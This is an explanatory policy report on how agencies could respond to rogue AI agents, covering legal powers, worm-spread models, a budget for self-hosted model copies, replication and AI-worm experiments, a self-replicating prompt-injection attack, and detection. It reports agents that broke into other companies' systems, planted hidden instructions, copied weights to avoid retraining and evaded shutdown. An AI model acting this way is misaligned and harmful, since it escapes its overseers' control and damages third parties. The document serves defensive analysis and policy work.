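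The recovery practice covers how to restart safely and how to avoid reinforcing the bad behaviour if it happened during training. Under the reporting practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach its target, and give their responders timelines and transcripts. This would have helped several victims in 2026, who did not learn what had happened until months later.

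The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar makes the most detailed criticism, arguing that the agencies wrote for developers and left out victims. He objects that they excluded prompt injection and backdoored models, which a victim would experience in much the same way as any other attack. He also points out that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. A developer can revoke only the credentials it controls, so the victim has to find and cancel the rest.

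His company sells security products, and several of his recommendations, such as keeping audit logs longer and monitoring how each agent uses its accounts, describe work that security companies sell. That doesn't make him wrong, and his point about tokens is practical, because a stolen token can remain valid after the agent that stole it has stopped. His broader complaint is somewhat less fair. The agencies did include a duty to notify victims, though a voluntary one, and a document on running safer tests is not the obvious place to explain how a hospital should respond to a break-in. Under existing arrangements, victims can already follow his own advice to treat such an event as an intrusion and report it to CISA and the police.

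The practices are not legally binding, but they may still gain some force. Writing in National Law Review, a lawyer on a NIST task force and coauthors expect them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. A victim suing over a break-in could ask why the developer had ignored advice from three federal agencies. Insurers and customers could write the same definitions into questionnaires and contracts. These effects would come after the damage and would not give CISA any authority during an incident.

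### Guidance for organisations that use agents

Companies that use agents rather than build them already had some official advice. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. TechInformed identified them as CISA, the NSA, the NCSC and their counterparts in Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies told organisations to start with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information, and to give agents more independence only gradually.

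Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists the five groups of risks in the 30-page guidance: excessive permissions, flaws in design and configuration, agents that pursue goals in unintended ways, failures that spread through networks of agents, and records too obscure for anyone to tell who was accountable. The agencies recommend that organisations keep an inventory of their agents and the agents' credentials, monitor agents alongside human users, and require a person's approval for irreversible actions, such as making a payment or deleting data.

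This addresses part of the Mitiga executive's criticism, because he too wants companies to inventory their agents and treat each one as a user with an identity. The approval requirement would also prevent the unauthorised payment in the table, if the organisation enforced it outside the agent's control. The NCSC's chief technology officer similarly argued for safeguards and real-time oversight in August, and the centre's later interim guidance added a way to shut agents down in an emergency.

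But all of this advice is for an organisation that can control the agent. Hugging Face could have kept a perfect inventory of its own agents and still suffered the attack in July. The useful advice for a company in its position is much older and applies to any intruder, human or not. It should fix known flaws promptly, limit what each account can reach and keep logs where an intruder cannot alter them.

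### NIST's plan for a two-part response guide

Many organisations base their incident response procedures on NIST's SP 800-61, first published in 2004. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is written for cybersecurity incidents, which leaves open how much of an AI system's own misbehaviour it should cover.

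In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, his slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, Nelson (2026) distinguishes the roles an AI system can play. If it is the victim or target of an attack, the event fits the working definition that NIST shares with CISA's playbook. An AI system can also help an attacker write more convincing fraudulent emails, or help a defender deceive an attacker with a decoy.

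NIST is considering a two-part structure, with cybersecurity incidents in Part A and misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions in a possible Part B. The reasoning, MeriTalk reports, is that a system can be technically secure and still do damage through a wrong answer or an unsafe decision. If an agent broke into another company, both parts would seem to apply, with the victim following Part A and the developer following Part B. The false police report would fall under Part B alone.

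NIST has set no deadline for either part and has not committed to producing Part B. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to add AI incidents to existing response doctrine, as Raunak and Cihon (2026) reminded the workshop in *AI Incident Management*. A new edition of SP 800-61 would give response teams a common procedure for control incidents, which they now lack. It would not settle which agency is in charge, because SP 800-61 is advice for each organisation's own responders and gives no one authority over anyone else.

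### What CISA can compel

CISA can give orders, but only to civilian departments of the federal government, not to the military or the intelligence agencies. It does this through binding operational directives, or emergency directives when a threat is urgent. In December 2020, after Russian intelligence had hidden a backdoor in SolarWinds Orion, a network-management product, CISA ordered civilian departments to disconnect the product or power it down.

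It could presumably do the same with a misbehaving AI agent. A directive could reach every civilian department within hours, which would help if the agent had access to tax records or benefit payments. But it would bind the departments using the agent, not the company running the model, which could keep serving its other customers.

CISA's compulsory powers over private companies are mainly powers to demand information. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena an internet provider to identify the owner of a vulnerable system, if the system appears to be connected with critical infrastructure and CISA has been unable to identify the owner by other means. CIRCIA also lets CISA subpoena covered companies that seem to have failed to report an incident. CISA must first ask for the information, and it can issue the subpoena if it has no adequate answer after 72 hours. The Attorney General can then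 ask a court to enforce it.

These subpoenas could help CISA reconstruct an attack on a power company. They would be much less useful for finding a self-hosted copy of an agent, because the server it ran on might have no security flaw and no connection to critical infrastructure. Whoever rented the server would probably have no duty to report anything.

Otherwise, CISA depends on cooperation. In December 2024 it published a draft update of the national plan for responding to cyber incidents, which divides the work into asset response, threat response, intelligence support and the affected organisation's own response. The plan is expressly not a set of step-by-step instructions. A developer whose agent has broken into someone else's systems may be the only organisation able to end the attack, but it has no obvious place among these four lines of work because it is not quite the victim or the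 criminal.

### Removing a program under a court warrant

In the United States, the usual authority for deleting malware from other people's computers without their consent is a warrant issued to the FBI under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A judge can normally authorise a search only within the judge's own district, which is of little use against a program that has spread across the country. Since December 2016, the rule has also allowed warrants for remote access outside the district if someone has used technical means to conceal a computer's location, or if investigators are looking into a particular type of hacking offence and the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

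The FBI used this power in April 2021, after intruders had broken into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world. The intruders had left web shells, small programs that let them return and issue commands, on hundreds of servers in the United States. The FBI deleted the web shells by sending a command through them, without first asking the servers' owners. It did not fix the flaw that had let the intruders in or search for other malware they might have installed.

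A similar operation could remove the control programs or malicious packages that a rogue agent had left behind, but Rule 41 is for investigating crimes. The five-district provision covers investigations of computer damage under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If an agent spread without anyone wanting it to, prosecutors might struggle to identify anyone who had committed the offence. The law was easy to apply to Robert Morris because he had released his worm on purpose, even though it spread much faster than he expected.

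Prosecutors would have a stronger case if someone had stolen the model's weights or kept a copy running after learning what it was doing. They might also persuade a judge that a crime had probably occurred before they knew whether a person was behind it, just as they often seek warrants against hackers they cannot yet name. Early uncertainty about whether anyone had instructed the agent could therefore help prosecutors, at least until the evidence showed that nobody had. The theory is largely untested, and an American warrant would in any case give the FBI no clear authority over a server in another country.

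### Britain's advisory agency and the new Bill

The NCSC has fewer formal powers than CISA. It warns, advises and helps victims, but it cannot fine a company or order it to disconnect a machine. Its parent, GCHQ, can interfere with computers under a minister's warrant, but this is an intelligence power and does not let the NCSC direct a private company. Sector regulators enforce the existing cybersecurity rules, which date from 2018 and cover essential services such as energy and health, and certain digital services such as cloud platforms.

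The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these rules to many data centres, IT service providers and critical suppliers. A company would have to send its regulator an initial notice of an incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72, and the most serious breaches could cost it £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee data centres. The rules would apply to independent data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt and to companies' private ones with at least ten. One copy of a model needs far less than a megawatt, so someone could run it in an office that no regulator supervises.

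Ministers tabled an amendment on AI incidents on 19 October 2026. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government understand how such incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith's more critical *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes what appears to be the same proposal, a new clause that would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world.

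The House of Lords added the AI clause, and the Bill had returned to the House of Commons at the latest reported stage. Miller, in *Cyber security*, writes that the clause would allow the government to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Miller, who works at the technology company HelmGuard, objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. If the courts read the clause literally, a business that had never monitored its agents might escape an inquiry that a more careful competitor would face.

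The American definition handles this somewhat better, because it includes limits that the operator left implicit. Under both systems, reporting near-misses is voluntary. Miller gives the example of an agent at his company that tried to fetch secrets from live systems before a safeguard stopped it. Because the attempt caused no incident, the company would not have had to tell anyone, although it would interest other companies using the same model.

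### Ordering a developer to stop a model

Neither CISA nor the NCSC has a general power to order an AI developer to stop running a model. In the July incident, OpenAI itself decided which models to shut down and when, and there is no public report of an order from any government.

In the British debate, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, proposed a "kill switch" amendment that would have let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports that the government resisted the amendment, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". That is a reasonable objection to a national off switch, but a weaker one to an order that names a single model and a single company. Such an order would face a different problem because most of the leading developers are American and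 run many of their models outside Britain.

The Bill may offer a more indirect route. As introduced in November 2025, it would let a minister direct regulated organisations to take specific steps where national security requires it, and the government gave isolating high-risk systems as an example. A minister might use this power to make a British data centre or cloud company cut off a customer that was running a dangerous copy. The minister would give the order, so the NCSC's role would be to supply technical advice. Someone would also need to have found the copy first.

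A power to stop a model would have helped little in the summer of 2026, because the developers were willing to stop their agents once they understood what was happening. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an alert about agents probing the internal network. An official with the power to overrule them would have needed to know about the alert, and no law required OpenAI to report it to CISA. The case for such a power is stronger where a developer knows about the danger but disagrees with the government about how serious it is, or where stopping the model would cut off paying customers.

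## How worms spread and what an AI agent needs to copy itself

To stop a self-hosted agent that was copying itself, officials would need to know how many copies there were and how quickly the number was growing. A simple equation from epidemiology estimates both fairly well for computer worms. It works less well for AI agents, because each copy needs expensive hardware that the agent must either pay for or steal.

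### The growth of a worm

A worm that attacks machines at random spreads much like a disease in a population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The usual model is the logistic equation:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

I is the number of infected machines and t is time in hours. N is the number of machines the worm could infect, usually those with a particular software flaw. β (beta) is the number of vulnerable machines that each infected machine takes over per hour at the start, when nearly all its targets are still uninfected. dI/dt is the number of new infections per hour, and 1 − I/N is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected.

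At first almost all vulnerable machines are uninfected, so the number of infected machines grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2/β hours (ln 2 is about 0.69). The rate of new infections peaks when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. After that, more and more of its attacks hit machines it already controls, and the outbreak levels off.

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fits this equation to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. The first version spread poorly because a programming mistake made its copies attack the same sequences of addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July. The paper estimates β at about 1.8 from the number of attacks arriving each hour at one organisation, which means the number of infected servers doubled roughly every 23 minutes. At that rate, a worm goes from 1%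 of its targets to 99% in about five hours. Code Red had reached most of its targets before a built-in timer stopped it at midnight UTC.

Some infected machines had inaccurate clocks, which kept the worm active until its timer allowed it to spread again on 1 August. This time β was only about 0.7. The program had not changed, so the researchers inferred that owners had patched slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in between. Patching lowered N, and it also lowered β because each random attack was less likely to find a target. The number of infected machines still doubled about once an hour.

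Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, was far faster. The worm fitted into a single network packet of about 400 bytes, and an infected machine could keep sending packets without waiting for replies. The number of infected machines initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds, equivalent to a β of nearly 300 an hour. Slammer reached most of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

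The equation leaves out repairs. If owners clean infected machines at a rate of δ (delta) per hour, an outbreak can grow only while β is larger than δ. Owners would have had to clean each infected server within about 33 minutes on average to stop Code Red from growing in its first hours. Nobody could organise that by hand across the world, so measures that lowered β, such as patching clean machines and blocking the worm's traffic, were more useful.

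The model also assumes that every infected machine attacks at the same rate and chooses its targets at random. Two later worms of 2001 did not fit these assumptions. Code Red II favoured nearby addresses, which helped it spread inside an organisation once it was past the firewall. Nimda had at least five ways to spread, including email and the back doors Code Red II had left. Staniford and colleagues could describe these worms but had no comparably simple equation for them.

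### A disease-control centre for computers

Staniford and colleagues expected future worms to be worse. They calculated that a worm given a list of vulnerable machines in advance could infect nearly all of them in tens of seconds, too quickly for people to respond. They also worried about slow worms that disguised themselves as normal traffic. They estimated that such a worm could take over more than 10 million machines, and its author could keep sending it updates.

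They proposed a national or international counterpart to the US Centers for Disease Control, which would treat worms and viruses as threats to national security. CERT had been coordinating experts since 1988, but it relied heavily on people to report problems. A worm that finishes spreading in under a minute leaves almost no time to coordinate a response, and one that hides in ordinary traffic may not be reported at all. They therefore argued for an institution that would study outbreaks and prepare for them all the time, as public health bodies watch for influenza before anyone declares an epidemic.

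An AI agent that copied itself would probably spread more like a slow worm than a fast one. Moving a large model takes minutes or hours, so responders would often have time to act if they noticed the copying. Noticing it would be hard, because large file transfers and busy processors are normal at any company that works with AI.

### Prompts that copy themselves

Some attacks fall between a worm and a self-copying agent. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a prompt that could spread among AI email assistants. Such an assistant searches stored messages for relevant information before it writes a reply. If one of those messages contains hostile instructions, the assistant may follow them and copy them into its reply. The recipient's assistant then stores the reply, and the process can repeat.

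A self-replicating prompt is a prompt injection that can reproduce. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a different threat from a model copying itself, because only the text moves. The prompt runs on models that other people have already set up and pay for, so it needs no processors or income of its own.

The logistic equation fits this case reasonably well. N is the number of assistants that read messages from outsiders and can send their own, and β depends on how often they write to one another and how often the model obeys the instructions. Requiring a person's approval before an assistant sends anything would lower β sharply. A few companies run the models behind many assistants, and they could filter the text or retrain the model to ignore it, which is help that defenders lacked against Code Red. Defenders could also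 share the text as an indicator of compromise, although this would work less well if the assistants reworded it as they passed it on.

In the summer of 2026, agents in AISI's tests planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools. These instructions are not publicly known to have copied themselves, but the tests show that an agent can write prompts like these without being asked. If such a prompt did spread, it could outlast the agent that wrote it.

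### What a self-hosted copy needs

A self-hosted copy needs much more than a prompt does. First, it needs the model's weights, and the most capable commercial models usually run only on computers that their developers control or approve. An agent using such a model over the internet cannot simply copy it, as Air and colleagues found when they set up their tests. Their agents built on Claude and GPT models could only install Qwen, a Chinese model with published weights, on the machines they broke into. A commercial agent could pass its task to a published model in the same way, but the surviving copy would be a different and perhaps less capable model following the same instructions.

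Weights are also bulky. The largest Qwen model in the tests took up about 119 gigabytes, and larger models can take up a terabyte or more. The WannaCry worm of 2017, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service, was only a few megabytes.

The agent then needs processors with enough memory to hold the weights. Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs) designed for data centres. Air and colleagues ran their largest Qwen model on two Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Smaller models ran on a single older processor for $1 to $2 an hour. Only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable hardware, but this fraction is growing and capable models are getting smaller.

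The copy also has to pay for those processors or steal access to them. Large cloud companies ask customers for payment details and often for proof of identity, which is a considerable obstacle for software with no legal identity. Some smaller suppliers accept cryptocurrency, and an agent could also persuade or pay a person to open an account. With stolen passwords, the copy doesn't have to pay, but it depends on somebody else's account. In the July incident, the agents that took over a customer's application at Modal had this kind of access, although the model itself stayed at OpenAI.

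Finally, a copy needs persistence, the ability to keep running after something goes wrong. A rented server stops when nobody pays for it, and a stolen account stops working when the owner changes the password. The copy would need to restart after an interruption and probably keep a backup of its weights elsewhere. It would also have to stay on task for weeks with nobody to correct its mistakes. A worm such as Slammer had almost none of these problems, because it carried everything it needed in one packet and ran on computers its victims were already paying to run.

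### An illustrative budget

Nobody has measured the finances of a self-hosted agent in the wild, so this example uses invented figures to show which quantities matter.

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 2.2 hours. Sixteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the model with some room to spare. At $2.50 an hour for each processor, they would cost $960 a day.

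Suppose each copy earns r = $2,000 a day, honestly or dishonestly, and costs c a day to run, leaving a daily profit of r − c = $1,040. Suppose also that setting up a new copy costs K = $20,000, including deposits, intermediaries and failed attempts. If the copies reinvest all their profit, their number doubles every K ln 2/(r − c) days. With these figures, that is $20,000 × 0.69 / $1,040, or about 13 days. A lone copy would need about 19 days to save enough for a second, but the doubling time approaches 13 days once many copies pool their profits.

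| Situation | Daily income (r) | Daily running cost (c) | Set-up cost (K) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents processors at a profit | $2,000 | $960 | $20,000 | Doubles in about 13 days |
| Income falls below cost | $800 | $960 | $20,000 | Loses $160 a day and cannot grow |
| Steals access to processors | $2,000 | $0 | $20,000 | Doubles in about 7 days |
| Steals access and sets up cheaply | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 | Doubles in about 17 hours |

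When income is below cost, the population may still survive for a while. A copy with $20,000 in savings could lose $160 a day for about four months. Paying for successors would use up its savings faster, so to keep going it would need stolen money or money from its controllers, if it had any.

Theft changes the problem more than the table shows. A copy on stolen processors needs no income to survive, and it can spread whenever it finds another suitable machine. In the last row, money is almost no longer the limit. The time needed to find a machine, break in and move the weights would matter more, and the number of suitable machines would limit how far the agent could spread, much as N does for a worm. But owners can take back stolen access without warning.

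The budget, like the worm equation, can include removal. The average copy must last long enough to pay for its replacement, which takes about 19 days in the first row and 10 days in the third. If defenders found and removed the average copy sooner, the population would shrink even though every copy was profitable while it lasted. Defenders can stop the growth without finding every copy immediately, but they have to keep finding copies, because a few survivors could start it again.

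The formula also gives implausible results if the growth continues for long. After six months, the first row would have about 11,600 copies earning a total of $23 million a day. Long before then, the copies would probably compete with one another for work or victims, push up the price of processors and attract attention. The income is the weakest assumption, because an agent skilled enough to earn $2,000 a day reliably would compete with people who run the same model and have legal bank accounts.

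At the prices Air and colleagues give, a smaller model running on a single processor would cost $24 to $48 a day. It would need much less income to keep running than a larger one, but it would probably earn less too.

### What the replication tests found

AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, broke replication into separate skills: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a secure system, setting up a model on new hardware and persisting there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, succeeded at least half the time on 15 of 20 task groups when given ten attempts at each task, according to Air and colleagues. The models could rent computers through cloud companies' interfaces but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably. No agent had to complete the whole process, so one that passed most of the tests might still have failed to replicate because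 of one step it could not do.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, shows success rates on the institute's self-replication evaluations rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These are scores on test tasks, so they do not mean that a model would escape 60% of the time. AISI noted that several of the necessary skills were improving only in controlled, simplified environments.

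In May 2026 Air and colleagues instructed agents to break into a server, copy a model's weights and the software needed to run it, and start a working copy, all in a single run. The smaller Qwen model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.6, which was installing Qwen rather than itself, succeeded in 29 of 36. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36.

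The largest Qwen model's 19% success rate excludes the 77 of 124 attempts it refused. Including them lowers the rate to about 7%. But refusals give little protection against someone determined to spread a published model, because that person can reword the instructions or retrain the model.

In another test, the researchers gave one instruction to an agent on a rented machine in Canada, and copies then spread in a chain to machines in the United States, Finland and India without further help. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, close to Code Red's doubling time in August 2001. This comparison overstates the agent's ability, because the researchers had prepared each machine with a simple flaw, suitable processors and a discoverable password, and had told the agent where to find its next target. They suggest that the main obstacle on the open internet would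 probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs, but they did not test this.

The following month, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, described a test on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. Their worm used a published model that could run on one GPU. Unlike the machines that Air and colleagues' agents took over, most of the infected machines did not need a GPU, because they could run the small program around the model and send prompts to an infected machine that had one. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines.

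The worm gained administrator access in only 44% of individual attempts. Most failures happened because the model made mistakes when writing its attack code. But copies could return to a difficult machine and try a different approach without penalty. Guan and colleagues had installed no antivirus or intrusion detection, and every machine had at least one flaw for the worm to find. On a network with active defences, each failed attempt could alert defenders.

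The spread was slower than the comparison with a worm might suggest. The number of infected machines initially grew roughly linearly, whereas the logistic equation predicts early acceleration, and it rose by about three a day on average over the week. The 33-machine network was probably too small and varied for the equation to fit well, and the timing is hard to interpret because the researchers used a shared pool of processors. In the main runs, the worm did not have to install its own model on infected machines. When the researchers tested that step separately, it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

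Air and colleagues' agents moved complete copies of a model, but only along a prepared route. Guan and colleagues' worm chose its way through a varied network, using specialised tools to help it copy itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the worm experiment as stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. This is fair, because Guan and colleagues deliberately avoided making the worm stealthy. People told the agents to spread in both experiments, so neither measured whether an agent would decide to spread by itself.

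Both tests have large gaps, since neither required a copy to find paying work, pass an identity check or survive for months while someone tried to remove it. But neither included the strongest models of late 2026, and the increase from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 suggests that results from a prepared environment can become outdated quickly.

### Two threat models

In METR's 2024 rogue replication threat model, as Air and colleagues summarise it, agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown are a distinct class of threat. The main worry is a growing population of copies that no one controls. Under the illustrative budget, a copy must have the weights, earn or steal more than it spends, and replace itself before someone removes it. If those conditions hold for long enough, even a small number of copies could grow into a large population.

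An agent may be able to copy itself without being inclined to. According to Air and colleagues, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. But in a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents which indicated that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. These results show that the behaviour is possible in a test, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary use.

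An agent's inclination to copy itself could also come indirectly from its task. An agent with a goal that takes months has a reason to avoid being switched off and to obtain more computing power, because both make success more likely. A person can also tell an agent to spread. If that person then abandons the agent or loses control of it, as Robert Morris did with the worm he wrote in 1988, the result may be hard to distinguish from an agent that started copying itself without being told to.

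Hardware could also limit an agent's ability to copy itself. A rogue leading commercial model would first have to get its weights past the developer's security, and might then need specialised equipment to run. Researchers disagree about how easily governments and cloud companies could cut off the supply of rented processors. Stricter identity checks would help, but smaller suppliers might not apply them, and an agent could use a stolen account. Air and colleagues expect hardware to become less of an obstacle as smaller published models improve.

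Anthropic and OpenAI have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but removed it from those thresholds in 2026, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether it can release a model. Measured ability rose over roughly the same period, so these changes do not show that the danger has fallen. A government relying on these policies for an early warning may not get one.

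A 2026 threat model describes highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which could run an entire hacking campaign against well-defended networks without human oversight. To qualify, an agent must be able to do roughly what ten experienced hackers could do over several months with up to $1 million. It would have to maintain its own infrastructure, coordinate its copies, obtain computing power and money, avoid shutdown and adapt to new defences. The model starts with deliberate use because states and criminals would have strong reasons to build such an agent. Operators could later lose control of it if its goals diverge from theirs, an adversary hijacks it or interactions among many agents go wrong.

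The timing is very uncertain. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every seven or eight months, they might manage month-long technical tasks between about 2028 and 2030. Air and colleagues cite a faster doubling time of roughly four months, which would bring those dates forward. But "manage" here means succeeding half the time, and a single conspicuous mistake can make a campaign fail. Skill at software tasks also may not carry over to staying hidden for months. Such an agent would become practical only when the slowest-improving of the necessary skills was good enough.

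The replication tests suggest that a self-copying agent may not need to be nearly this capable, because small models could already spread across easy targets with some help. A cybersecurity agency might therefore first encounter a clumsy agent that someone released on purpose and that survives mainly on neglected machines. It would be easier to remove than a skilled agent running a months-long campaign, and more like the worms the agency already knows.

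### What carries over from malware

Like any malware, a self-copying agent needs machines to run on, credentials to get into them and networks to reach them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists ordinary measures that still interrupt the spread of a worm like Guan and colleagues', including patching, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and dividing a network into sections. CISA and the NCSC already recommend such measures, and an organisation can take them without knowing whether an attacker is a person, a conventional worm or an AI agent.

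AI agents face a hardware constraint that most malware does not. A worm such as Code Red could run on any vulnerable web server, but an AI agent needs access to processors that can run its model. This makes cloud companies and the owners of large computers unusually important in any response. Guan and colleagues' design weakens the constraint without removing it. Only five of the 33 machines were set up as GPU hosts, and a single host could serve copies on many weaker machines. Disconnecting one GPU host would not necessarily end the outbreak, because infected machines could switch to another.

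A copy that rents its hardware also needs income, which involves banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges. Financial investigators already trace ransomware payments, but that money goes to criminals, and the malware can keep running without it. Freezing a self-hosted agent's account could stop the agent itself, if it had no savings elsewhere and had not stolen its computing power.

The agent's choice of where to go next is harder for existing methods to handle. Code Red used a flaw that analysts could identify, and every server patched against it reduced the number of machines the worm could infect. An agent can look for a different flaw on each machine. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the worm used published advisories to exploit flaws made public after the model's training ended, gaining full control in 41 of 67 attempts. N then includes machines with any flaw the agent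 can exploit, and it can grow during an outbreak whenever someone publishes a new flaw. Patching still helps, but an agency could not declare the danger over once everyone had installed a particular patch.

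## Detecting an agent and establishing what it is

An agency cannot count an agent's copies or warn its next victim until somebody has noticed one. Even then, the agency may not know what it has found. Hugging Face recognised in July that an autonomous system had broken in, but OpenAI did not discover that the agents were its own until four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. The methods defenders developed for malware are fairly good at revealing an intruder but much less useful for establishing whether anyone sent it.

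### How defenders recognise malware

The simplest method is to compare files with a list of known malware. Security software runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. Identical files always produce the same string, and changing one character in a file produces a completely different string. Once an analyst has identified a malicious file, everyone else can search for its fingerprint without understanding what the file does.

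Network addresses work in a similar way. Most malware contacts a server to collect instructions or deliver stolen data. Defenders who know the server's address can block it and search old logs for machines that have contacted it.

Behavioural rules describe actions, regardless of which file or server is involved. A rule might raise an alarm when a word processor opens a command line and downloads a program, or when something encrypts thousands of files in a minute. They can catch malware nobody has seen before, but they also flag unusual things employees do for good reasons.

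Agencies such as CISA and the NCSC make these methods more useful by passing one victim's findings to others. The findings help the next victim only if the intruder reuses the same file, server or sequence of actions. Human attackers often reuse them because writing new tools for every target takes skilled people a long time.

### An intruder that writes its own tools

An AI agent can write a new program for each target in minutes, so the fingerprint of a program found at one victim may match nothing at the next. The program that connects the agent to its model may stay the same, and so may the model's weights, but the weights could be on a machine the victim never sees. Compressing or slightly retraining a model also changes its fingerprint.

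Addresses become less useful when an agent works through ordinary cloud services, as the agents did at Modal in July. A company that blocked every large cloud provider would also block services its own staff need for their work.

An agent that signs in with a stolen password may not need malware. The logs then show an employee's account opening files it has permission to open. Rules that flag suspicious behaviour can still help, because the agent has to look for secrets, obtain more access and move data. But a company's own AI agents may also run hundreds of commands in the middle of the night, so an intruder stands out less as the company uses more agents.

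False alarms add up quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company records 50,000 sessions a day, two of which belong to an intruding agent. A rule that flags 95% of the intruder's sessions and 0.5% of legitimate ones would produce about 250 false alarms a day and roughly two real ones. If the company's own agents raised the false-alarm rate to 2%, its staff would have about 1,000 false alarms a day to check.

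Combining rules can greatly reduce false alarms. If a second rule had the original error rates and made its mistakes independently, the two rules would both flag only about one legitimate session a day, and would still both flag nearly all of the intruder's sessions. Real rules often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Hugging Face found its intruders through a combination of alerts.

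### The agents CISA has already met

The best official evidence on attacks that use AI agents is CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November. An agentic offensive framework is a tool that lets a human attacker automate parts of an intrusion with AI agents. CISA names five, including ARTEX and Cairn, and reports that it has responded to numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

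CISA's main finding is that the frameworks let attackers work faster, choose more victims and try more ways in, using the same tactics against the same flaws. The agency's advice is therefore mostly familiar, such as patching promptly and dividing networks into sections. For detection, it tells organisations to look for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, and to keep their logs on a separate, protected system.

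The FBI had warned about ARTEX on 13 November. Some intruders went from choosing a target to obtaining privileged access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, MeriTalk reports. Elastic has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells tools for responding faster, but even a much longer interval would leave little time for one victim to warn another.

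The scale of the attacks is less certain. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that intruders tried to enter more than 2,250 environments belonging to customers of the software company ConnectWise, and that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 of them as compromised. Accounts of CrowdStrike's research on Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, differ widely. The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breached targets in 11 days, while iAfrica reports more than 200 targets and at least nine compromises. An agent can attempt a break-in with very little effort, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of damage.

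Indicators of compromise are still somewhat useful because many attackers use the same framework, ARTEX. CISA's alert contains none, but it links to the FBI's warning, which lists some. An independent researcher has also released free detection rules. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code from GitHub in October, but copies and a commercial edition are still available. Anyone who rewrote the framework could make some of the indicators useless.

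The frameworks also favor speed over stealth, and Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, expects this to lead them into honeypots and tripwires. A honeypot is a decoy computer, and a tripwire might be a fake password that raises an alarm when someone tries it. Employees have no reason to use either, so there are few false alarms. Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents at work for about a month in the autumn.

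According to The Vanguard USA, the US agencies' October practices suggest that AI developers place similar traps, known as canaries, to catch agents that have left their test environments. Decoys are a good way to detect agents, whether or not anyone is directing them. But defenders would have to keep changing the decoys, because an agent can learn what common ones look like from published security advice.

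### Agents without a human operator

CISA's finding about tactics probably applies to an agent with no human operator, at least while it is breaking in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited software flaws, stole credentials and gained administrator access, as human intruders do. A hospital's or bank's existing defences should therefore work about as well against a rogue agent as against a criminal using the same model.

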